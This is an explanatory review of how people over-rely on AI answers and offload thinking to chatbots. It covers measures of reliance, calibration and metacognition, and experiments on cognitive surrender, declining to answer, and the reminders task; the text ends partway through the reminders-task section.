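# Over-reliance on AI and cognitive offloading, and how people are trained against them

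## What over-reliance and cognitive offloading are, and how they are measured

Over-reliance on AI means accepting AI output that is wrong. Cognitive offloading means using an external aid, such as a notebook, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce the mental work of a task. Both predate chatbots, and psychologists of automation were already writing in the 1990s about people who relied on machines too much or too little. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made both possible on more tasks because they answer fluently on almost any subject, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers have since tried to train people out of both habits, and whether the training works depends a good deal on what they measure.

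In 2023, lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. They had not noticed, though looking the cases up would have shown that they did not exist. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the incident as evidence that skilled professionals also accept wrong output when it sounds plausible. Offloading can harm people even when the output is correct. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a student who keeps bringing coding problems to a mentor and getting help with the solutions. A good mentor eventually stops because the student is not learning to code, but a chatbot keeps solving the problems, and the student still cannot write a program alone.

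Over-reliance requires a wrong answer, whereas offloading can weaken skills even when every answer is right. Ibrahim and colleagues draw a similar line between over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a single instance, and over-dependence, a pattern of substituting the system's work for one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. Offloading can also be harmless or useful. For example, few people mind being worse at mental arithmetic, because calculators are very reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. Ibrahim and colleagues think language models differ from calculators because they make more errors and take over writing, reasoning and judgement together. Only the first of these reasons weakens as models improve.

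### Trust, reliance and when relying is sensible

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system, while reliance is what a person does with the system's output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it is the best option available. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Over-trust, which is more trust than the system's reliability warrants, can lead to over-reliance, but someone in a hurry can also over-rely on a system they have little trust in.

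Several related terms describe how people come to accept wrong output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny.

Relying on an AI is sensible when it is more accurate than the person on the kind of case at hand. Schemmer and colleagues explain that if the AI's errors are random, a person who wants as many right answers as possible should always follow the AI if it is more accurate on average than they are, and never follow it if it is less accurate. If the errors follow a pattern that the person knows, they can decide case by case and may do better than either the AI or the person alone. This ability to tell right AI output from wrong and act on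 the difference is called appropriate reliance.

Under the usual definition, a person can over-rely on an AI even when following it was the best available choice. If an AI is right 99 times in 100 and nothing suggests that the present case is the exception, following it is the best choice, but an experimenter will still score this as over-reliance when the AI turns out to be wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition confuses misjudging how often the AI is right with failing to use the information in the particular case. They consider only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define over-reliance as siding with the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would.

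Comparing people with an ideal reasoner requires each person's own answer to every case and an estimate of what an ideal reasoner would do with it. Most experimenters use a simpler measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 reported over-reliance as the acceptance of wrong advice. A rate above zero on this measure does not prove that people were careless.

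### Rates of acceptance and rejection

The two basic measures are shares:

Over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Each measure has its own denominator, so neither gives the number of mistakes that follow. That number also depends on the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. A person who accepts 60% of wrong outputs will accept an average of 12 wrong outputs per 100 cases if the AI errs in 20 of them, and 0.6 if it errs in one.

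Both rates require an answer key, which ordinary questions to a chatbot often lack. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* describes a man who consulted ChatGPT, ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months and ended up in hospital. In October 2026, Illingworth reported putting the man's question to four chatbots. None repeated the mistake, and the remaining problem was what their answers left out. An experimenter can easily score a wrong diagnosis, but it is much less clear how to score acceptance of an answer that is correct but incomplete.

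Acceptance also conceals where an answer came from. If a doctor and an AI both miss the same tumour, the doctor's report agrees with a wrong output, but the AI may have changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They count only cases in which one of the two, person or AI, was right and the other wrong:

Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI right

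Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and someone who judged advice perfectly would score 1 on each. The method has spread quickly. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use relative AI reliance and 20 collect an answer before showing the advice. Its weakness is that people outside the laboratory seldom settle on an answer before seeing the AI's output. Schoeffer and colleagues add that a first answer may anchor the second. If so, these experiments probably find less over-reliance than everyday use would show.

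Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although its overall accuracy was 86%. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to it in 30% of cases where they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer in 72% of cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. For a second group, who also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI, the figures were 39% and 69%. Only the difference in switching was statistically significant, and it was borderline.

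Participants switched answers at almost the same rate whether the advice was good or bad. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one 28% of the time and moved to right advice 30% of the time. The paper is therefore too generous in taking the 72% of cases where they kept their right answer as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. High self-reliance, taken alone, may reflect stubbornness rather than that ability.

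### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory, a set of methods for studying how well people tell a signal from noise, separates good judgement about advice from a general readiness to take it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study how people detect faulty AI outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built a model of advice-taking on their proposal. Let H be the share of right outputs that a person accepts, and F the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts, which is the over-reliance rate. Then:

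d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d′ (d-prime), measures discrimination. It is zero when a person accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, and grows as the two rates move apart. The second, c, measures response bias. It is negative when the person tends to accept advice, whether right or wrong, and positive when they tend to reject it. The formulas assume that how sound the outputs seem to the person follows one bell curve for right outputs and another of equal width for wrong ones.

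Applying the first formula to the average switching rates in the hotel-review experiment shows that highlighting improved d′ from nearly zero (about 0.04) to about 0.23.

Berger and colleagues analysed ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted its answer in only 34% of cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where it disagreed and was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and also leaned towards rejecting its advice, which made over-reliance a smaller problem than under-reliance.

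The best bias depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. In Berger and colleagues' model, a neutral bias works best when the two are about equally good, and accepting more advice improves results when the AI is better. In one of their datasets, also of hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%, so people would have done better just by accepting more advice. With book reviews, people (88%) were slightly more accurate than the AI (84%) and their bias was already close to neutral, but they lacked discrimination.

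### A worked example

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. A person either accepts its answer or works the case out alone, and is right half the time when working alone. Before training, the person accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. After a course that stresses how often AI makes mistakes, the person accepts 60 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones.

| | Before training | After training |
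|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 12 | 9 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 45% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 25% |
| Cases worked out alone | 12 | 31 |
| Correct among those | 6 | 15.5 |
| Total correct | 82 | 75.5 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The person made worse decisions after the course, even though their over-reliance rate fell by a quarter. On average, rejecting three more wrong answers gained 1.5 correct cases, but rejecting sixteen more right answers lost eight. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have got 80 cases right, while the person averaged 82 before the course and 75.5 after it. A researcher who reported only over-reliance would miss this decline and call the course a success.

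Little of the loss came from greater caution. If the person had kept a d′ of 1.4 and only become cautious enough to lower over-reliance to 45%, they would still have accepted about 72 of the right answers and finished with a little over 81 correct. The rest of the loss came because the person had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so too many of the new rejections were of right answers.

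The person's own skill also matters. The same change in acceptance would have been an improvement for someone who is right more than about 84% of the time alone, because they would lose little accuracy by working a case out afresh.

Guo and colleagues offer a general way to split a shortfall like this one into two losses. Discrimination loss is the gap between the person's actual score and the best score anyone could reach while siding with the AI equally often. Reliance loss is the gap between that best score and the ideal decision-maker's score, and it comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom. They express both as fractions of the most an ideal combination of person and AI could gain over the better of the two alone. A course in spotting errors should reduce discrimination loss, and telling people the AI's true accuracy might reduce reliance loss.

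For yes/no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues derive the minimum share of an AI's recommendations that a person must accept to match the AI's accuracy, which is relevant to any training that makes people more sceptical. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, that share is 2*a* − 1. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the minimum is 80%, so someone who rejects a quarter of its recommendations will be less accurate than the AI alone, however well they choose which ones to reject.

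### Why agreement and reported trust are poor stand-ins

Many experiments report how often people agree with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 paper on self-assessment and reliance, gives the common formulas. The agreement fraction is the number of decisions that match the AI's divided by all decisions, and the switch fraction is the number of times a person changed to the AI's answer divided by the number of initial disagreements. Neither accounts for whether the AI was right, so two people with the same agreement fraction can differ widely in accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with ten yes/no recommendations, seven of them right. A person who accepts only the seven right ones scores 100%, while a person who accepts four right ones and all three wrong ones scores 40%.

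Final accuracy is a better measure, and 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review report it, but it too can mislead on its own. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI with 70% accuracy, where two changes to the way it presents its advice each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first change, people accept less of the advice, but everything they accept is correct. With the second, they accept 90% of the advice, and every rejection is a mistake. The second group catches none of the AI's errors, so their accuracy would fall if the AI got worse.

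Self-reported trust is an even less direct measure of whether people rely on AI appropriately. In the hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust in the AI on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, while the rate of switching to correct advice rose from 30% to 39%. Raees and Papangelis note that people can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. A course may therefore lower trust ratings without changing how people use AI.

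In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers, and seven of the experiments used a simulated AI. The measures also apply to doctors and lawyers, but the typical values may differ for them.

### Confidence in one's own answers

To decide whether to accept an AI's answer, people have to weigh it against their own. AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail and being skilled in using them, helps people judge the AI's answer. Metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, helps them judge their own answer. Researchers usually study monitoring by asking people to rate their confidence after each answer and comparing the ratings with whether the answers were correct.

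Calibration is agreement between how confident people are and how often they are right. If someone reports 75% confidence over a run of questions, good calibration means getting 75% of them right, in the example that Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, use. A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

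Expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|)

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. One measure of it is the probability that the person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates the two no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

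A person can have good calibration without good sensitivity, or the reverse. A student who gets 70% of questions right and reports 70% confidence on every one has perfect calibration but no sensitivity, and can't tell which answers to check against the AI. A student who reports 60% on every right answer and 50% on every wrong one has poor calibration but perfect sensitivity, and knows where to ask for help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on the confidence that AI systems report, observes that a simple rescaling can often fix calibration afterwards, while improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training. Something similar probably holds for training people: telling them that they are overconfident may lower all their ratings without showing them which answers are wrong.

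Sensitivity depends on how hard the task is. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) explain that people look more self-aware on easy tasks than on hard ones, and that someone who is purely guessing cannot know which guesses were right. They therefore recommend a measure called meta-d′, which is based on d′. Here d′ measures how well a person tells apart the things the task is about, such as real and fake reviews, not how well they tell right advice from wrong. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge of their own answers would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives metacognitive efficiency. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the person's decisions was lost when they rated their confidence.

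Even the better measures are unreliable for individuals. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on existing data. All 17 correctly fell when Rahnev corrupted a few per cent of the confidence ratings. But many depended strongly on how well people did the task, and most gave scores that matched poorly when the same people were tested again in another session. A course that makes people better at a task can therefore raise their sensitivity scores without improving their self-knowledge. One person's before-and-after change may also be mostly noise, so group averages are safer to use.

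### Unaided performance

A person who accepts every right answer from an AI and rejects every wrong one scores perfectly on reliance but may be learning nothing. To detect harm from offloading, researchers have to measure unaided performance, or how well the person does the task without the AI. The usual experiment randomly assigns people to work with or without AI for a while, then takes the AI away and gives everyone the same kind of task. Liu and colleagues ran a series of these trials with 1,222 people, measured both performance and how often participants gave up, and found harm after about ten minutes of assistance.

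To show that using an AI reduced people's skill, a study has to compare them with people who never had the AI. Scores would normally drop when help is removed, so a drop alone is not evidence of lost skill, but scoring below the comparison group is. A test given right after the AI is removed may also pick up lost momentum or irritation, and only a later test can separate these from lost skill.

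## Why people accept wrong answers from AI

A person who accepts a wrong answer from an AI has usually had several chances to catch it. They may notice that something seems off. If they do, they must decide whether checking is worth the effort, and the check may miss the error. Finally, they accept the answer or override it.

People may accept a wrong answer from an AI because they never doubt it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, start from dual-process theory, which holds that people think either quickly and intuitively or slowly and deliberately, and that they deliberate when they sense conflict or uncertainty. They argue that a fluent, confident answer from an AI can suppress that sense of conflict, so the person never starts to deliberate. An answer that contradicts what the person expected can instead make them think harder. People are therefore most likely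 to accept wrong answers that match their own first guess.

### When checking is worth the effort

For someone who does consider checking, a check is worthwhile when

chance the answer is wrong × chance the check catches the error × loss avoided by catching it > cost of the check

Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a case cited by a chatbot does not exist. A two-minute search would expose 90% of invented cases, and an invented case in a court brief would take ten hours to fix. The search would save an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 600 = 27 minutes, far more than the two minutes it takes. If the lawyer puts the chance at 0.2%, the expected saving falls to about one minute and the search no longer seems worthwhile.

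People act on their beliefs about these quantities, and the beliefs can be wrong. They may underestimate how often the AI errs or doubt that they could find an error, or they may ignore the loss because someone else will bear it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to supervising AI systems that write software, argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow code review is a rational choice even for someone who means to be careful. There is some evidence that people do weigh the effort of checking. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research in which people relied on an AI more when its output took more effort to check.

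People also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. An AI's draft contains an error with probability q, and finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

An error caught in time costs R minutes to repair, and a missed one costs c minutes later on. Another minute of checking pays for itself as long as q × s′(V) × (c − R) is greater than 1, where s′(V) is the rate at which the chance of finding the error is still rising. Solving for the point where it equals 1 gives the best checking time:

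V* = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If the error rate is below the threshold q†, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, so q† is about 0.85%. The best checking time is about 12 minutes if one draft in ten contains an error, and under a minute if one in a hundred does.

If one draft in ten contains an error but the person believes it is one in a hundred, they check for under a minute and leave errors in about 8.5% of drafts, ten times as many as someone with an accurate belief would. Each draft seems to take about 12 minutes less, but it takes 33.5 minutes more once later repairs are counted. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would waste only about 7 minutes, so in this model too much trust wastes more time than too little.

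Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, not people, so the results are better evidence of the value of checking than of how people check. The model also assumes that anyone who keeps looking will find errors at a steady rate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes a different pattern, in which a quick look catches the obvious errors, but catching the rest requires redoing the calculation, finding outside sources or asking an expert. Many users stop after the quick look, and some could not do the more demanding checks.

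### Automation bias and complacency

Much of the research on automation bias and complacency concerns pilots and other operators of automated systems. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows a recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning even though the other instruments read normal. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Complacency grows as people come to trust a system, and it makes rare errors especially easy to miss.

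In the checking formula, a complacent person underestimates the chance of an error. Errors of commission are harder to explain as an attempt to save effort, because the person may already have the contrary evidence in view. The possible loss still seems to matter. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites a 2000 finding by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that people made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for accuracy.

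A pilot can usually check a warning against other instruments, but people who ask a chatbot a question often have nothing to check the answer against unless they work it out themselves, which is the effort they hoped to avoid.

### Three experiments on cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten. Participants with AI access could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

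Study 1 compared 121 people working alone with 238 who had the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −1.1, meaning that people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and strongly inclined to accept both. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence by 11.7 points, from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

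In Study 2, 485 people had access to the chatbot, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone also attempted one baseline puzzle without the chatbot. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the baseline puzzle, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the puzzles with AI access. It mainly made people less able to solve a puzzle themselves, including when they had rejected the chatbot's answer. People followed 72.3% of wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it, so the limit did not clearly make them more willing to follow bad advice.

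Study 3 dropped the time limit. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%). Payment and feedback made people better at telling good advice from bad (d′ was about 1.2, against 0.3 in the control group), with little increase in general scepticism (c was about −0.8, against −1.0). The experiment cannot show how much each contributed, since the same people received both.

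Part of the improvement probably came from people solving the puzzles more carefully. On the puzzle without AI, the group with payment and feedback got 64.2% right and the control group got 42.4%. People who work out an answer themselves can compare it with the chatbot's.

### Surrender or sensible deference

Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from cognitive offloading by who directs the reasoning. In an interview for Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave gives the example of offloading to a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the person still directs the reasoning. In surrender, the person hands over the decision itself without noticing.

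Shaw and Nave inferred the difference between surrender and offloading from outcomes rather than observing it directly. Among cases where people consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer, they counted following the answer as surrender (73.2%) and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong. This scoring counts people as having surrendered even if they studied the chatbot's explanation and were honestly persuaded by it. The figures also leave out people who accepted a right answer without reading the explanation.

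The choice of wrong answers may also make the 79.8% follow rate overstate the chatbot's influence. The chatbot gave the answer that people tend to reach by themselves, and those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many of the people who "followed" bad advice may therefore have been about to give the same answer anyway. In Study 1, access to a chatbot giving wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't consult it, wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly 27% of consultations. That is a substantial harm, but far smaller than the follow rate suggests.

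Whether deferring was sensible also depends on what people could have achieved without the AI.

| Condition | Right without AI | Right with AI access, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Study 2, 30-second limit | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Study 3, control | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

People with access to the chatbot did slightly better in four of the five conditions, even though it was set up to be wrong half the time. Based on the Study 1 figures, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Participants also had no reason to suspect that it had been manipulated. Outside the payment condition, a wrong answer had no consequences for them, so by the checking formula they had little reason to check.

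Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and can even be the best policy when the AI is more accurate than the person. Much of what people did in their studies fits that view, but not all of it. In Study 3, people were no less confident when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. The group that received payment and feedback still followed 58% of its wrong answers, although they could solve nearly two thirds of the puzzles alone and were finding out that its advice was often wrong. However, each person had only six puzzles with AI access, so they had few chances to learn this.

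### Losing the option of "I don't know"

People who are unsure can also decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, on whether access to AI changes how often people decline. Everyone was given the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animation. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all the questions wrong. Leading models were often right on the same questions, so the experiments don't test how accurate AI is.

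In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the share fell from 44% to 3%. It also fell, from 35% to 1%, when the AI's answer appeared beside each question without people asking for it. In the experiments that scored accuracy but did not pay people for it, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Only one experiment measured confidence, which was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

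In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In one of these, which included a reminder of the payment on every question, people with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2% and got 16% right instead of 11%. They also asked the AI for advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average, down from 5.3. Payment made people somewhat more careful, but they were still far less willing to admit ignorance than people without AI, who declined 41% of the questions when paid.

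Whether delegating to an AI is sensible depends on what people know when they do it, and nobody had told the participants that the AI was unreliable on these questions. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was almost always wrong. The payment scheme made answering worthwhile for anyone who thought they had a better than even chance of being right, so people who were about 75% confident in an answer were acting consistently when they gave it, though they were wrong to be that confident.

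The researchers also infer from the drop in accuracy that people abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. Some probably did, but the scoring was lenient enough to accept green, brown or blue for the turtle, so many of the lost correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The safer reading is that when an answer is available, people need to know less before they feel ready to reply. Nobody has yet tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right.

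### What makes an answer convincing

An AI's plausible manner would do little harm if people judged its answers by the features that go with being right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examined which features people go by in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In the advice-taking part of the game, each team first agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations, before settling on a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for picking one of the two AIs at random.

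The researchers measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations. The best predictors of a right answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question, which alone identified right answers with 76% accuracy, and whether it reasoned coherently, which alone did so with 72%. The players' choices followed more superficial features. The presence of quotations predicted their choice of explanation with 70% accuracy, compared with 66% for similarity in meaning to the question and 63% for shared words. Only one feature was among the strongest predictors of both right answers and players' choices, namely whether the explanation rested on specific evidence from the question. These are correlations, so they do not prove that adding quotations would make a wrong answer more persuasive.

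When players gave a recognisable reason for changing their answer, it was most often that the AIs agreed (54.8% of decisions), followed by their own knowledge (35.0%). They rarely cited explanations (4.4%) or confidence scores (2.2%). Ignoring the scores was reasonable, because choosing by confidence score when the AIs and the players disagreed did little better than chance.

An AI that agrees with a person's mistake can make them less likely to correct it. Teams that were wrong at first failed to adopt an AI's right answer only 3.9% of the time overall, but 64.5% of the time when one AI had endorsed their wrong answer and the other had the right one. Those teams relied too much on one AI and too little on the other. Asking a second chatbot is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, at least for someone who already has an answer in mind and is glad to hear it confirmed.

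Gor and colleagues report over-reliance of only 1.7%, but this figure is not comparable with the 79.8% in Shaw and Nave's first study. It is the share of initially right answers that teams gave up for an AI's wrong one, so it excludes cases in which a team had no right answer to give up. In about half of all cases, the teams had no answer or little confidence in one, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases, so this was mostly a good policy, but the teams also accepted many wrong answers that the 1.7% does not include.

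Written explanations can lead people to accept more of an AI's answers without making their own judgements more accurate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, with and without help from GPT-4. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 80% of the time. When it gave written reasons, people accepted more of its wrong verdicts and rejected fewer of its right ones, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They also took longer, presumably because they read the reasons. Laypeople spent about 12 seconds on a case with written reasons and 7 seconds on one with only a verdict.

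*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a paper on company chatbots, suggests that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, whereas links to sources make checking easier. In the checking formula, an explanation lowers the perceived chance of an error, and a source reduces the effort of looking for one.

An AI's humanlike manner may also lead people to accept wrong answers, but there is little evidence for this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike cues cause surrender. It also reports that people who attributed emotions and feelings to an AI were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice.

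### Who is most prone

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor in Shaw and Nave's experiments. In Study 1, each standard deviation increase in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. People with higher trust also consulted the chatbot more often, so they saw more of its errors. People who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong advice, and across the three studies, people who enjoy thinking problems through were also less likely to follow it. However, neither trait predicted following advice in Study 2. These findings are all correlations, so they do not show that lowering someone's trust would make them better at spotting errors.

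Expertise gives less protection than one might expect. Chen and colleagues compared 47 trained tutors with 48 laypeople and report over-reliance of 66.0% for the tutors and 74.4% for the laypeople, with under-reliance of 19.5% and 13.1%. These averages include a condition in which participants saw no AI verdict at all, where "over-reliance" just meant getting wrong the cases that the AI also got wrong. Leaving that condition out gives a fairer comparison:

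| | Tutors | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the AI's wrong cases, without seeing its verdict | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Over-reliance with AI | about 70% | about 80% |
| Under-reliance with AI | about 18% | about 11% |

The AI's wrong verdicts raised laypeople's error rate on those cases by about 26 points and tutors' by about 18. But the tutors also rejected more of the AI's right verdicts, which were four times as common as its wrong ones. Averaged over all conditions, the tutors got 71.2% of their judgements correct, compared with 74.7% for the laypeople and 80% for the AI alone. The tutors were no better than the laypeople at judging praise without AI, so this experiment is more about the confidence that comes with professional training than about superior skill. The experiment also encouraged trust by making the AI right on the first five cases of every condition.

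Gor and colleagues found a similar trade-off among quiz players. Strong teams tended to reject good advice, weak teams tended to accept bad advice, and some teams of medium skill balanced the two errors best. Teams also became better at using the AIs over the tournament. When the two AIs disagreed, how often teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0%.

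## Why people hand thinking to AI, and what it does to unaided skill

The tutors and quiz players in those experiments saw an AI's answer and had to decide whether to believe it. In everyday use, people first decide whether to think something through themselves or ask the AI. Psychologists such as Risko and Gilbert, who wrote about cognitive offloading in 2016, studied this kind of decision before today's chatbots existed, mostly by looking at how people use notes and reminders.

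### The decision to offload

Using an aid saves effort and may give a better result, so it is worthwhile when

effort saved + value of success × (chance of success with the aid − chance of success alone) > cost of using the aid

Suppose someone is going shopping, and forgetting anything would mean another 20-minute trip. Without a list they remember everything 90% of the time, and with one 99% of the time. Leaving aside the effort of remembering, a list saves them an average of 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 minutes, so it is worth the half minute it takes to write. If they believe they remember everything 98% of the time without a list, the list appears to save only 0.2 minutes, so they won't write one.

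People cannot know their exact chance of succeeding alone, so they go by how confident they feel. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* summarises earlier evidence that people set more reminders when they expect to forget, even after researchers account for how good their memory actually is. This holds for people who generally lack confidence and for anyone facing an unusually hard task. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, found that people also rely on confidence when they think of using reminders without being told how.

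Chatbots give people even more reason to offload, including those who are sure they could succeed alone, because asking takes seconds and can save a lot of work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) saw this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* when they piloted a programming experiment with online workers. About 35% of the people they had told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings.

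### The reminder task

To find out whether people offload too much, researchers need to know what the best choice was. Gilbert and colleagues designed the "optimal reminders task" for this purpose. As *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* describes it, participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in ascending order. Occasionally a circle briefly changes colour, and participants must drag it to the edge of that colour instead when its turn comes. They can remember this or set a reminder, for example by moving the circle close to that edge straight away.

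In some rounds participants have to rely on memory and in others they have to use reminders, so the researchers learn how accurate each person is both ways. In the remaining rounds people choose between remembering for full points and using reminders for fewer. The number of points at which the two options pay equally well is

break-even value of a reminder = full points × accuracy with memory ÷ accuracy with reminders

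Suppose a circle remembered without reminders earns 10 points, and someone is right 60% of the time from memory and 96% of the time with reminders. The two options break even when a circle remembered with reminders earns 6.25 points. Someone who still chooses reminders when it earns only 5 averages 4.8 points per circle instead of 6.

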